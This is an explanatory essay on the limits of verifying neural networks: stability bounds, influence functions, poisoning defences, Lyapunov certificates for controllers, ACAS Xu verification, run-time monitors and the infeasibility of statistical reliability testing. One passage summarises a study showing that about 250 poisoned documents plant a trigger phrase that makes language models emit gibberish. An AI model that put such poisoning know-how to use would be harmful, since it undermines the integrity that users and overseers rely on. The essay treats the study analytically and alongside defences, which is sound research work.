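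The adjustment assumes that only the mix of pictures differs and that the relationship between pictures and correct answers is unchanged. It can't account for snow if no labelled picture shows any. It would also fail if dirty lenses on the new cars raised the night-time error to 20 per cent, since the true average would then be 11 per cent. *Counterfactual Model Testing* considers cases where the population and the data quality change together, and notes that most earlier work makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

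Other methods estimate accuracy from the network's confidence or from how often several networks agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that under distribution shift, confidence no longer reliably tracks accuracy, and agreement can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. Its method compares the network's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, and usually gives better estimates than earlier methods. This works as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

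Every method of estimating a detector's accuracy without labels relies on assumptions. Suppose a new camera produces 1,000 blurred pictures of dark shapes, and the detector reports no pedestrian in any of them. Its accuracy is 100 per cent if the shapes are bushes and zero if they are people. The pictures and outputs are identical in both cases, so any calculation that uses only these must give the same estimate.

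### What could serve as an uncertainty set?

A control engineer describes the possible disturbances with an uncertainty set, such as all gains between 0.75 and 1.5 times the design value. The limits have a physical meaning, and the engineer can check them by measuring a batch of motors. Several VNN-COMP problem sets are attempts to find something similar for images and language.

In one of them, MetaRoom, the disturbance is a movement of the camera. This is close to what a control engineer would want, because a robot's designer can measure how much its camera shakes. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems in 2025, but the movements were extremely small, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

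Another set of problems uses a generative network that draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the car ahead and four for the surroundings. The verifier checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every scene drawn from a small range of those numbers. α,β-CROWN proved this for 9 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for the other 12. Changing the five numbers can alter a picture so much that the result lies outside any small ball around the original. The proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that it can draw every road that a car will meet.

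One set of language tests uses sentences reworded without changing their meaning, with each version converted into a list of 30 numbers. The test is whether a classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box that contains all versions of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved that it does for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. These results don't settle how the classifier handles actual sentences, because a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence, and another rewording may fall outside the box.

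Distance is an especially poor measure of change in language. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. An engineer can still test a language model on many rewordings, but the result is an average over the sentences tested and gives no bound on the model's behavior for other sentences.

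## How much does a network change when its training data change?

Engineers often change a training set, for example by deleting a mislabelled photograph, adding pictures from a new city, or unknowingly including documents that someone has tampered with. If replacing any one example barely changes the result of training, the training method's generalisation gap is provably small. Theorists can prove this stability for simple models, but not for deep networks as engineers train them. Even a different random seed can change how a network behaves.

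### Why a stable method must generalise

A training method has uniform stability ε if replacing any one example in any training set changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most ε. If the method makes random choices, the change is averaged over them.

Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1 by averaging n training numbers from the same range. Replacing one of them changes the average by at most 1/n and the squared error by at most 2/n, which is 0.00004 for 50,000 examples. A lookup table that stores every training label and guesses on all other inputs is as unstable as possible, because its loss on a training example can jump from 0 to 1 when that example is replaced.

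In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) used this definition to bound the generalisation gap. If we replace one training photograph with a fresh one from the same source and train a second model, the original photograph is a training example for the first model but new to the second. Averaged over all possible training sets, the first model's loss on it is the training error, and the second model's loss on it is the error on new data. Stability means that these losses differ by at most ε, so the average gap is also at most ε, regardless of the number of parameters.

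For a bound that holds with a stated probability, Bousquet and Elisseeff measure the effect of leaving an example out. If this changes the loss by at most β, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + 1) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples, 95 per cent confidence and β = 1/n, the added terms come to 0.027. With β = 0.001 they exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) later removed most of the extra factor of √n that makes these terms so large.

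Regression with a penalty on large weights meets the requirement, because its β is inversely proportional to the number of examples and to the strength of the penalty. But Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that a stable method has to make a significant number of training errors. If a model makes no training errors, its generalisation gap is its entire error on new data, and ε can't be smaller than that. The small Inception network fitted every CIFAR-10 training label and reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy, so its training method has an ε of at least about 0.14.

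When one training example is removed, a classifier can be much more stable on average than in the worst case. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a picture by a vote among the k most similar of its n training pictures. Removing a randomly chosen training picture can change the label of a new picture only if the removed picture is among those k, which has probability k/n. For k = 5 and n = 50,000, that is one in 10,000. In the worst case, the removed picture is among the k and its absence changes the label.

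### Two training runs that differ by one example

In *Train faster, generalize better* (2015), Hardt, Recht and Singer calculated the stability of stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs step by step. The runs start from the same weights and use the examples in the same order, but their training sets differ in one example.

Assume first that the loss is convex, meaning that its curvature is never negative, and that the curvature has an upper limit C. If the step size is at most 2/C, a step on a shared example never moves the two sets of weights farther apart. At each step there is a chance of 1/n that the runs reach the example that differs. If no gradient is longer than L, each run then moves by at most L times the step size, and the distance between them grows by at most twice that. The loss changes by at most L times the distance, so

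ε ≤ (2L²/n) × the sum of the step sizes.

If L = 1 and training takes 10,000 steps of size 0.01 on 50,000 examples, the step sizes sum to 100 and ε is at most 0.004. After 500,000 steps, which is ten passes through the data, the bound is 0.2. If the curvature is also at least 0.1 everywhere, which a penalty on large weights can ensure, the bound is 0.0004 however long training lasts.

The loss of a neural network is not convex. Where its curvature is negative, gradient descent can move two nearby sets of weights down opposite sides of a ridge, so even a step on the same example may push them further apart. If the curvature is at most C in magnitude, a step of size η can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + ηC. At the edge of stability, where the largest curvature is about 2/η, this limit is at least about 3, so ten steps could magnify a difference about 59,000 times.

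Hardt and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink as a/t, where t counts the steps and a is a constant. The distance can then grow only as a power of t. The runs also stay identical until they reach the example that differs, which usually takes many steps, and by then the step size is small. Leaving out constants, the result is

ε ≤ T^(aC/(aC+1)) / n

for T steps, so the limit rises with longer training. The full formula, with C = 100, L = 1, a = 0.01 and one pass through 50,000 examples, gives an ε of about 0.0013. But all the step sizes then add up to only 0.11, so the weights can hardly move. With a = 1 they can move a hundred times as far, and the limit is 0.91.

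Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, investigated whether better proofs could improve these results. They constructed a convex loss that comes within a constant factor of the limit for convex losses, so that limit can be tightened by at most a constant factor. They also proved a tighter limit for non-convex losses with shrinking steps. For constant steps, they found losses on which the two runs separate exponentially, so ruling this out requires further assumptions about the loss or the data.

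Real networks seem much more stable than the theory guarantees. When Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks whose data differed by one example, the distance between the weights grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. The timing of the substitution also mattered, especially on ImageNet, where substituting an example early in each pass separated the weights considerably more than substituting one late.

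### Stability that ignores the data

Uniform stability covers every possible training set, including sets with random labels. The small Inception network fitted random labels with a generalisation gap of 0.90, so the same training procedure has an ε of at least 0.90 even when the labels are true. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the random-label experiments in 2016, concluded that progress would require a weaker definition of stability. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) raises the similar objection that uniform stability doesn't depend on the data, so it can't capture how much generalisation in deep learning depends on them.

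*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) measures stability on average over the data distribution rather than for the worst training set. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) considers all the weights that training passes through, but its stability parameter can grow with the square of the number of steps, which remains a problem for long training runs.

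Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, claims to separate the cases that stability explains from those it can't. The paper compares the predictions of two runs instead of their weights. If d(t) is the difference between the predictions after t steps, it assumes that

d(t+1) ≤ a(t) d(t) + b(t),

where a(t) describes how an existing difference grows or shrinks and b(t) is the new difference added at that step. Repeating this inequality over the run gives a "certificate" that limits the final difference and hence the generalisation gap.

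The paper's positive theorem adds little to the 2002 result, because any pair of runs satisfies the inequality with a(t) = 0 and b(t) = d(t+1), and the certificate is then the final difference. The negative theorem is that some models fit their training data exactly and predict well but have no small certificate. Its proof relies on benign overfitting in linear regression but does not derive the decisive step, that replacing one example changes some prediction substantially. The conclusion is still right when labels are noisy. A model that fits noisy labels exactly has no training error, but its error on new data is at least the noise, so the average gap between the two errors is also at least the noise and the certificate can't be small.

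Katende's experiments don't test this boundary. They use linear regression with 256 examples and 512 inputs, and the gradient-descent runs never fit the data exactly, ending with a training error of about 0.0645. Shuffling the labels left the test error at 0.0604, which suggests that the models had learned almost nothing from the correct labels. Raising the step size eightfold raised the certificate eightfold but changed the test error by only 0.00001. The Adam optimiser had both a far larger certificate and a much larger error, but Katende had not tuned its step size.

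### Estimating the effect of one example

Engineers may want to know which training examples caused a particular mistake. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the network, the effect of removing an example. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing an example with gradient g upsets this balance, and the minimum moves by approximately

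H⁻¹g/n,

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. The loss on a test input with gradient h then changes by about hᵀH⁻¹g/n. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to 100 measurements, with half the squared error as its loss. The best fit is their average, say 5. A measurement of 15 has a gradient of −10 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this measurement will lower the average by 0.1. The exact change is 0.101.

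The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that retraining would lead to the nearby new minimum. All three assumptions are usually false for deep networks. Even the network with two weights a and b has a curve of minima at ab = 1, along which the curvature is zero, so H⁻¹ doesn't exist. Practitioners make H invertible by adding a small positive number to every eigenvalue, but the estimate then depends on the number they choose. For example, adding 0.01 to an eigenvalue of 0.001 makes the estimated effect in that direction 11 times smaller.

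Researchers test estimates of how training examples affect a network by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom write in *MAGIC* (2025) that for large non-convex models, existing estimates often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their own method comes close to the best possible prediction by calculating how each example affects every later step of training. But it needs the complete record of one run, with all random choices held fixed, so a designer can't use it before training.

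### The same data with a different seed

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the examples. Changing the seed that determines these numbers produces a different network from the same data. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that changing a single bit of the starting weights made networks differ about as much as other sources of randomness did. Such differences between runs can hide the effect of one example, which makes that effect hard to measure by retraining.

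A network's average error varies much less than its individual answers. Keller Jordan argued in *Calibrated Chaos* (2023) that repeated runs of standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training produce networks with nearly the same accuracy on the distribution the data come from, and that much of the variation in their test scores comes from the limited size of the test sets. But two networks that are each wrong on 5 per cent of pictures could disagree on as many as 10 per cent of them.

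Differences between trained networks can be larger when the test data differ from the training data. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the standard test images and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions. They found similar problems in medical imaging, where networks with equal scores on the usual test differed on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

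Suppose a linear model has two inputs that are always equal in the training data, and a label equal to both. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, while one that starts at −0.1 and 0.3 ends at 0.3 and 0.7. Both models have zero test error if the inputs are also equal in the test data. If the second input fails in use and reads zero, the first model returns 70 per cent of the correct value and the second returns 30 per cent.

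Bursting in adaptive controllers has the same cause, but control engineers can prevent it by adding a test signal. Engineers can train several copies of a deep network and stress-test them, but this reveals only the differences someone thought to test for.

### Deliberate changes

In data poisoning, someone adds or alters training examples to change a model's behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to change the model's behaviour at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

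The poisoned models produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the input, and otherwise behaved normally. This behaviour is narrow and easy to notice, and the experiments don't show that the same number of documents would be enough for a more complex behaviour or for much larger models. The number of poisoned documents needed may be nearly constant because clean text almost never contains the phrase, so adding more clean text does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. For the same reason, an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem.

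Uniform stability would limit the damage from poisoning. If replacing one example changes the loss by at most ε, replacing 250 changes it by at most 250ε. But even if ε is 0.004, as in the convex example, the bound is 1, which is no limit at all on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1.

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) obtains a guarantee by changing the training method. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example affects only one network.

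Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 34 for "pedestrian" and 16 for "no pedestrian". In the worst case, each poisoned example enters a different network's training data and reverses that network's vote. After eight reversals the count is 26 to 24, and the answer is still "pedestrian". A ninth would produce a tie. The answer is therefore guaranteed against any eight added examples. Replacing an example counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers four replacements. The random seeds must be fixed so that networks whose data did not change are exactly the same after retraining.

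The guarantee needs no assumption about curvature or the number of parameters, but each network learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so it is less accurate. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 added training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Protection against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 501 separately trained models, even if they all agreed. The vote guarantees only that the answer would have been the same without the poisoned examples, so a guaranteed answer can still be wrong.

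## Can a feedback loop that contains a neural network be guaranteed?

Engineers can prove that a neural network will stabilise a plant if they have equations for the plant and the plant has only a few state variables. The proof covers every starting state in a stated region, which is the kind of guarantee control engineers expect. Current programs need a few seconds to prove this for a pendulum and almost a day for a cart that balances a pole.

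### A certificate worked by hand

Suppose the state of a plant is a single number x, and each step changes it to 1.5x + u, where u is the controller's output. Without control, any deviation grows by half at every step. The controller is a network with two hidden units:

u = −a × clip(x), where clip(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) − 1.

The function clip(x) equals x between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range, like a motor at full power. Training sets the number a. To certify the loop, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a positive quantity that falls at every step. Usually V is a second network trained along with the controller, but here V = |x| is enough.

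The engineer wants the guarantee to cover all starting states from −1.5 to 1.5. Suppose training uses the sample states 0.5 and 1 and stops at a = 0.6. V falls at both samples, since 0.5 becomes 0.45 and 1 becomes 0.9. A solver then searches the whole region for a nonzero state where V does not fall. The change in V follows a straight line between the bends at −1, 0 and 1, so checking the ends of each piece is enough. The solver finds a counterexample at 1.5, which becomes 1.65. The engineer adds it to the training samples, and retraining raises a, say to 1. States between −1 and 1 now halve at each step, and 1.5 becomes 1.25. The solver finds no more counterexamples, so V falls everywhere in the region except at zero. The state therefore never leaves the region and converges to zero.

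The engineer can also try larger regions without retraining. The proof works up to 1.9, just short of the true limit of 2. It fails at 2.1 because a state that starts there moves out to 2.15.

Checking samples cannot replace the solver. With a = 0.6, V does not decrease at states beyond 1.2. In a region that ends at 1.21, these are fewer than 1 per cent of the states, but every one of them diverges. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a method for plants with varying parameters, ends its first training stage when the rate of violations drops below 1 per cent, which is a good starting point for refinement but not a proof.

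States very close to zero cause a different problem. There V falls by only half of |x|, so a solver that can reliably confirm only falls of at least 0.001 has to leave out all states within 0.002 of zero. Many published certificates have a small gap like this and prove only that the state gets close to the resting point. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) closes the gap for a plant with three state variables, an iron ball that has to stay at a set height. A solver checks the outer region, and ordinary linear analysis covers states near the resting point.

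### What solvers have certified so far

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, trained controllers with 177 parameters for two plants, a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. Each plant has two state variables. Training the controller and the Lyapunov network from random weights often fails, so the controller first learns to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator. The Lyapunov network then adapts to that controller, and finally the two train together on counterexamples.

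The most successful Lyapunov network on the pendulum had 342 parameters and a design that makes V positive automatically, so the solver only had to check that V falls. The training region was a square with an area of 576, in units of angle times angular speed. The certified region inside it had an average area of 132, which grew to 821 when the solver also checked rings around the square. With a quadratic function as V, the areas were 60 and 324. But for the vehicle, the quadratic function had the larger certified area after the region was expanded, at 56 compared with 24. Runs with the 342-parameter network took about three to four minutes on average on a desktop processor. The pendulum was a fairly easy test because its motor had eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal.

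More state variables make the proof much harder. If a solver divides the range of each variable into ten parts, it has 100 boxes to check for two variables, 10,000 for four and a trillion for twelve. The table shows results from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which extended the verifier α,β-CROWN to plants that change continuously.

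| Plant | State variables | Time for the proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three similar plants | 2 | 3 to 4 seconds | Every start in the region ends up near the resting point |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 21 hours | The same |
| Quadrotor drone moving in a plane | 6 | 58 hours | The drone's state never leaves a certain region |
| Quadrotor drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof | Over a million simulated flights all converged |

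An older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours for the plants with two variables. For the drone in three dimensions, a search often found states where V does not fall, even after long training on counterexamples. Such states mean that this V can't prove the drone safe, but they don't show that the drone would crash.

Li and colleagues also found that two earlier methods did not ensure that the controller's output was correct at the intended resting point. One published controller produced 0.37 there instead of the required zero, so the plant could not rest at that point and the guarantee was unsound.

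Each proof also depends on the plant's equations. In the hand-worked example, suppose the true growth factor is g instead of 1.5. The loop then converges from any start below 1/(g − 1), so the certificate for starts up to 1.5 holds while g is below 1.67. With g = 1.7, a start at 1.5 diverges. An engineer can have the solver check a range of values for g, which gives the certificate a stability margin, but each uncertain parameter adds a dimension to the search.

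### Treating each unit as an uncertain gain

An older approach from control theory replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function satisfies, so there is no need to search the region. Lessard and colleagues did the same with the gradient in their analysis of optimisers. For x between −1.5 and 1.5, clip(x) lies between 2x/3 and x, so it acts like a gain between 2/3 and 1. This is called a sector bound. With a = 1, the next state is then between 0.5 and 0.83 times the current one, so the loop is stable in that region. Without a limit on x, the gain could be close to zero, and the bound would allow the state to grow by almost half at each step. For larger networks, *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) finds the local bounds by bound propagation.

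To combine many such bounds, engineers write them as quadratic inequalities. Let w stand for clip(x). Since w lies between 2x/3 and x, the product (w − 2x/3)(x − w) is never negative. Now take V = x², which changes by (1.5x − w)² − x² in one step. Adding twice the product can only increase this expression, and the result is

(1.5x − w)² − x² + 2(w − 2x/3)(x − w) = −(w − x/6)² − x²/18.

The right-hand side is negative for every nonzero x, so V always falls. For a network with many units, a computer searches for a quadratic V and a multiplier for each unit's inequality. Standard software can do this efficiently. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses the method for networks that keep the frequency of small power grids steady.

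The approach can reject safe controllers because it treats the units as if they varied independently. Suppose two units both compute clip(x), and the output is ten times the first minus ten times the second. The true output is always zero, but the sector bounds allow values up to 3.3x. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) derives tighter constraints for units that all apply the same function.

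An integral quadratic constraint has to hold only for totals over time, not at every moment, so it can also describe components with memory, such as an unknown delay. The small-gain theorem uses a simple case, which limits the total energy of a component's output to a multiple of the total energy of its input. With these constraints, engineers can analyse a neural network, a delay and an unmodelled vibration in the same calculation.

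### Networks that are stable by construction

Some networks are stable for every setting of their trainable parameters, so nobody has to verify their stability after training. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) describes a network with a memory m(t), an input s(t) and a list of activations w(t):

m(t+1) = A m(t) + B₁ w(t) + B₂ s(t) + b, and

w(t) = σ(D₁ w(t) + C m(t) + D₂ s(t) + c).

The activations w(t) appear on both sides of the second equation, so the computer has to solve for them at each step. The network is then a linear system in a feedback loop with its activation functions, a form that control engineers know how to analyse. Restrictions on the matrices ensure that a stability condition always holds.

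A network whose memory is a single number shows how this can work. Its next memory is tanh(θ) × clip(m) + s, where m is the current memory, clip limits it to a fixed range, s is the input and θ is the trainable parameter. If two copies start with different memories but receive the same inputs, each step multiplies the difference between their memories by at most |tanh(θ)|, which is 0.76 for θ = 1. Since tanh(θ) always lies between −1 and 1, the difference shrinks at every step, and the network remains stable whatever value of θ gradient descent produces.

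A stable network can still make a feedback loop unstable, just as a stable controller can. If the design also limits the network's gain, the small-gain theorem can guarantee that the loop is stable. For example, the three-stage plant discussed earlier remains stable with any network whose gain is guaranteed to be below 1, however large the network is. The theorem doesn't apply to a plant that is unstable by itself, such as the one in the hand-worked example. Engineers would first have to stabilise it with a conventional controller.

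### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a table of over 2 gigabytes to choose among five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. Because aircraft hardware has limited memory, developers of an early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs, which describe the distance between the two aircraft and their directions and speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network the system uses.

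*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that could check properties of these networks over whole ranges of inputs. The table lists some of the results.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
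| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |

The study settled 166 of 171 combinations of property and network in about ten days of computing. The 35 counterexamples were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so the specification was at fault there. But the counterexample after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the original table.

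These run times are now out of date. α,β-CROWN settled every collision-avoidance problem in the 2025 competition, and the rules that Ladner and colleagues give for 2026 allow at most six hours for a whole set of problems.

All these properties concern a single decision by a single network, so they don't establish that the aircraft will avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole loop by working backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even so, they usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of a faster intruder's path when the network ordered a turn that brought it back.

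They also proved that a modified system, which rounds positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them, has no near collisions under the same assumptions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Rounding leaves finitely many inputs to try, so the size of the networks hardly matters. The proof took 32 minutes. The original system, however, failed at 964 feet per second. Random testing would probably have missed that failure. The aircraft started at different altitudes, and in such encounters 1.5 million simulations found only 0.07 near collisions on average, none of them with the aircraft flying at more than 343 feet per second.

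### A backup controller and a monitor

Run-time assurance protects a loop without requiring any proof about the network. A monitor watches the plant and switches to a simple backup controller before the plant reaches a dangerous state. Conventional aircraft use similar arrangements. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

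Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 40 metres, and a reaction time of half a second adds 10, so the monitor must switch to the backup controller when an obstacle is 50 metres away. A network of any size, with any fault, then cannot make the car hit a stationary obstacle. But the guarantee depends on the brakes, the reaction time and the measured distance. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would still be moving at about 15 metres per second when it reached the obstacle.

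In the traditional design, engineers prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the checks provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. Such checks predict the plant's motion, so they need an accurate model and a computer fast enough to finish in time.

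A cautious monitor may also interrupt the network often. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after an interruption. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead returns control to the network and retrains it to make further interruptions less likely.

A monitor can't react to an obstacle that its sensors miss. If the car's monitor gets its distances from the same camera network as the main controller, and that network fails to detect a pedestrian, neither the main controller nor the backup will brake. Engineers can give the monitor a separate sensor such as radar, but then the guarantee depends on the radar. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that systems that rely on learned perception, such as one that chooses drone landing sites, should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical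 behaviour.

### Loops without equations

To prove anything about a loop that contains a camera, an engineer needs a model of how the plant's state determines the image. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of problems in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Together, the two networks form a controller with only four inputs, and the verifier checks whether its output stays close to a simple linear rule. If it does, engineers can analyse the loop by treating the controller as that rule plus a bounded error. As with the generated road scenes, the proof covers only images that the second network can generate.

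The plant model can also be a network. In another set of problems, a small network imitates a quadrotor's motion, and the stability proof applies to this imitation. The researcher at the University of Minnesota describes a common compromise in which physics supplies most of the model and a network learns the rest, such as how wheels slip on rough ground. The proof then needs a limit on the network's error, which measurements give only for the kinds of ground in the data.

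A missing specification is harder to replace. The ACAS Xu properties are inequalities between distances, angles, speeds and scores, but nobody has a formula that determines from a picture's pixels whether it shows a pedestrian. Language models have both problems. A model that answers customers' emails is part of a feedback loop, because each reply affects the next message, but no equations describe the customers, and no formula separates good replies from misleading ones. Engineers can still guarantee narrow properties of such a system. If the model can issue refunds, a monitor can block every refund above a set amount, whatever the model writes. The monitor can't check in the same way whether the model explained the refund policy correctly.

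## How do engineers approve a system they cannot analyse, and why does this trouble them?

Engineers who can't calculate how a component will behave can still test it, control how people build it and surround it with safeguards. Aviation regulators are writing rules for neural networks along these lines, and AI companies already release language models this way. But tests alone can't show that failures are as rare as aircraft designers require, and the usual supplements to testing work best on components that engineers can analyse.

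### What engineers lose without a calculation

The three-stage feedback loop with a gain of 4 tolerated an extra delay of 0.38 seconds. If a supplier replaces the loop's sensor with one that is 0.1 seconds slower, the designer can subtract to find the remaining margin, 0.28 seconds, without repeating the other tests. If engineers retrain a pedestrian detector on pictures of snow, however, training changes nearly every weight. The new detector may do worse on wet nights, so the old results for wet nights no longer count. Engineers have no way to confine the effects of a change, so they have to run all the tests again.

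Engineers also cannot build in a safety margin. An engineer who is unsure how much load a beam will carry can make it thicker, but nobody knows how to build a detector with twice the tolerance to fog that it needs. Overload tests don't help either. A boiler that holds at one and a half times its working pressure will hold at its working pressure, because stress in the steel rises with pressure. But a detector that finds pedestrians in thick fog may still miss them in thin mist.

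Failures are also harder to learn from than in the Rohrs case, where engineers could find the false assumption. When a detector misses someone, its engineers can add similar pictures to the training data and retrain it. If the detector then finds that person, they still don't know whether they have removed the cause of the failure or only corrected that one case.

### Three billion hours

Regulators require that each failure able to destroy a large passenger aircraft happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided that rate among them.

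If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at that rate would pass only one time in 20. This gives

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For one failure in a billion hours, T is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. If the system fails once during the test, the required time rises to about 540,000 years, even if the failure was bad luck. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day for a year without a failure, covers 2.9 million hours, which is enough to show a rate below about one failure in a million hours.

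In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. Their example was a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a single copy that just meets this requirement would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would run for 114 years before the first failure.

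Engineers could instead repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the testing can take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the last of these faults is so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

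Redundancy is the usual protection against hardware faults. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem. The same objection applies to neural networks that vote, especially if they learned from the same pictures.

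Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a slow system that computers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required time falls to about 1.3 years. The exception could apply to a neural network if someone collected enough correctly labelled pictures from the roads where the cars will drive. A detector that examines ten pictures a second would see about 108 trillion in 3 billion hours. A data centre that processed a million a second would need only 3.4 years for them, but someone would still have to collect and label them. A simulator can produce that many, but the result then applies to simulated roads.

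The argument applies to all software, including hand-written programs, so it does not show that neural networks are uniquely untestable. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Besides testing ordinary software, engineers can read the program, trace its logic and sometimes prove it correct. In *Design for Validation*, the NASA researchers Johnson and Butler therefore advise designers to keep life-critical systems simple enough for this kind of analysis, and a network with millions of weights is close to the opposite of what they recommend.

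### Alchemy or engineering?

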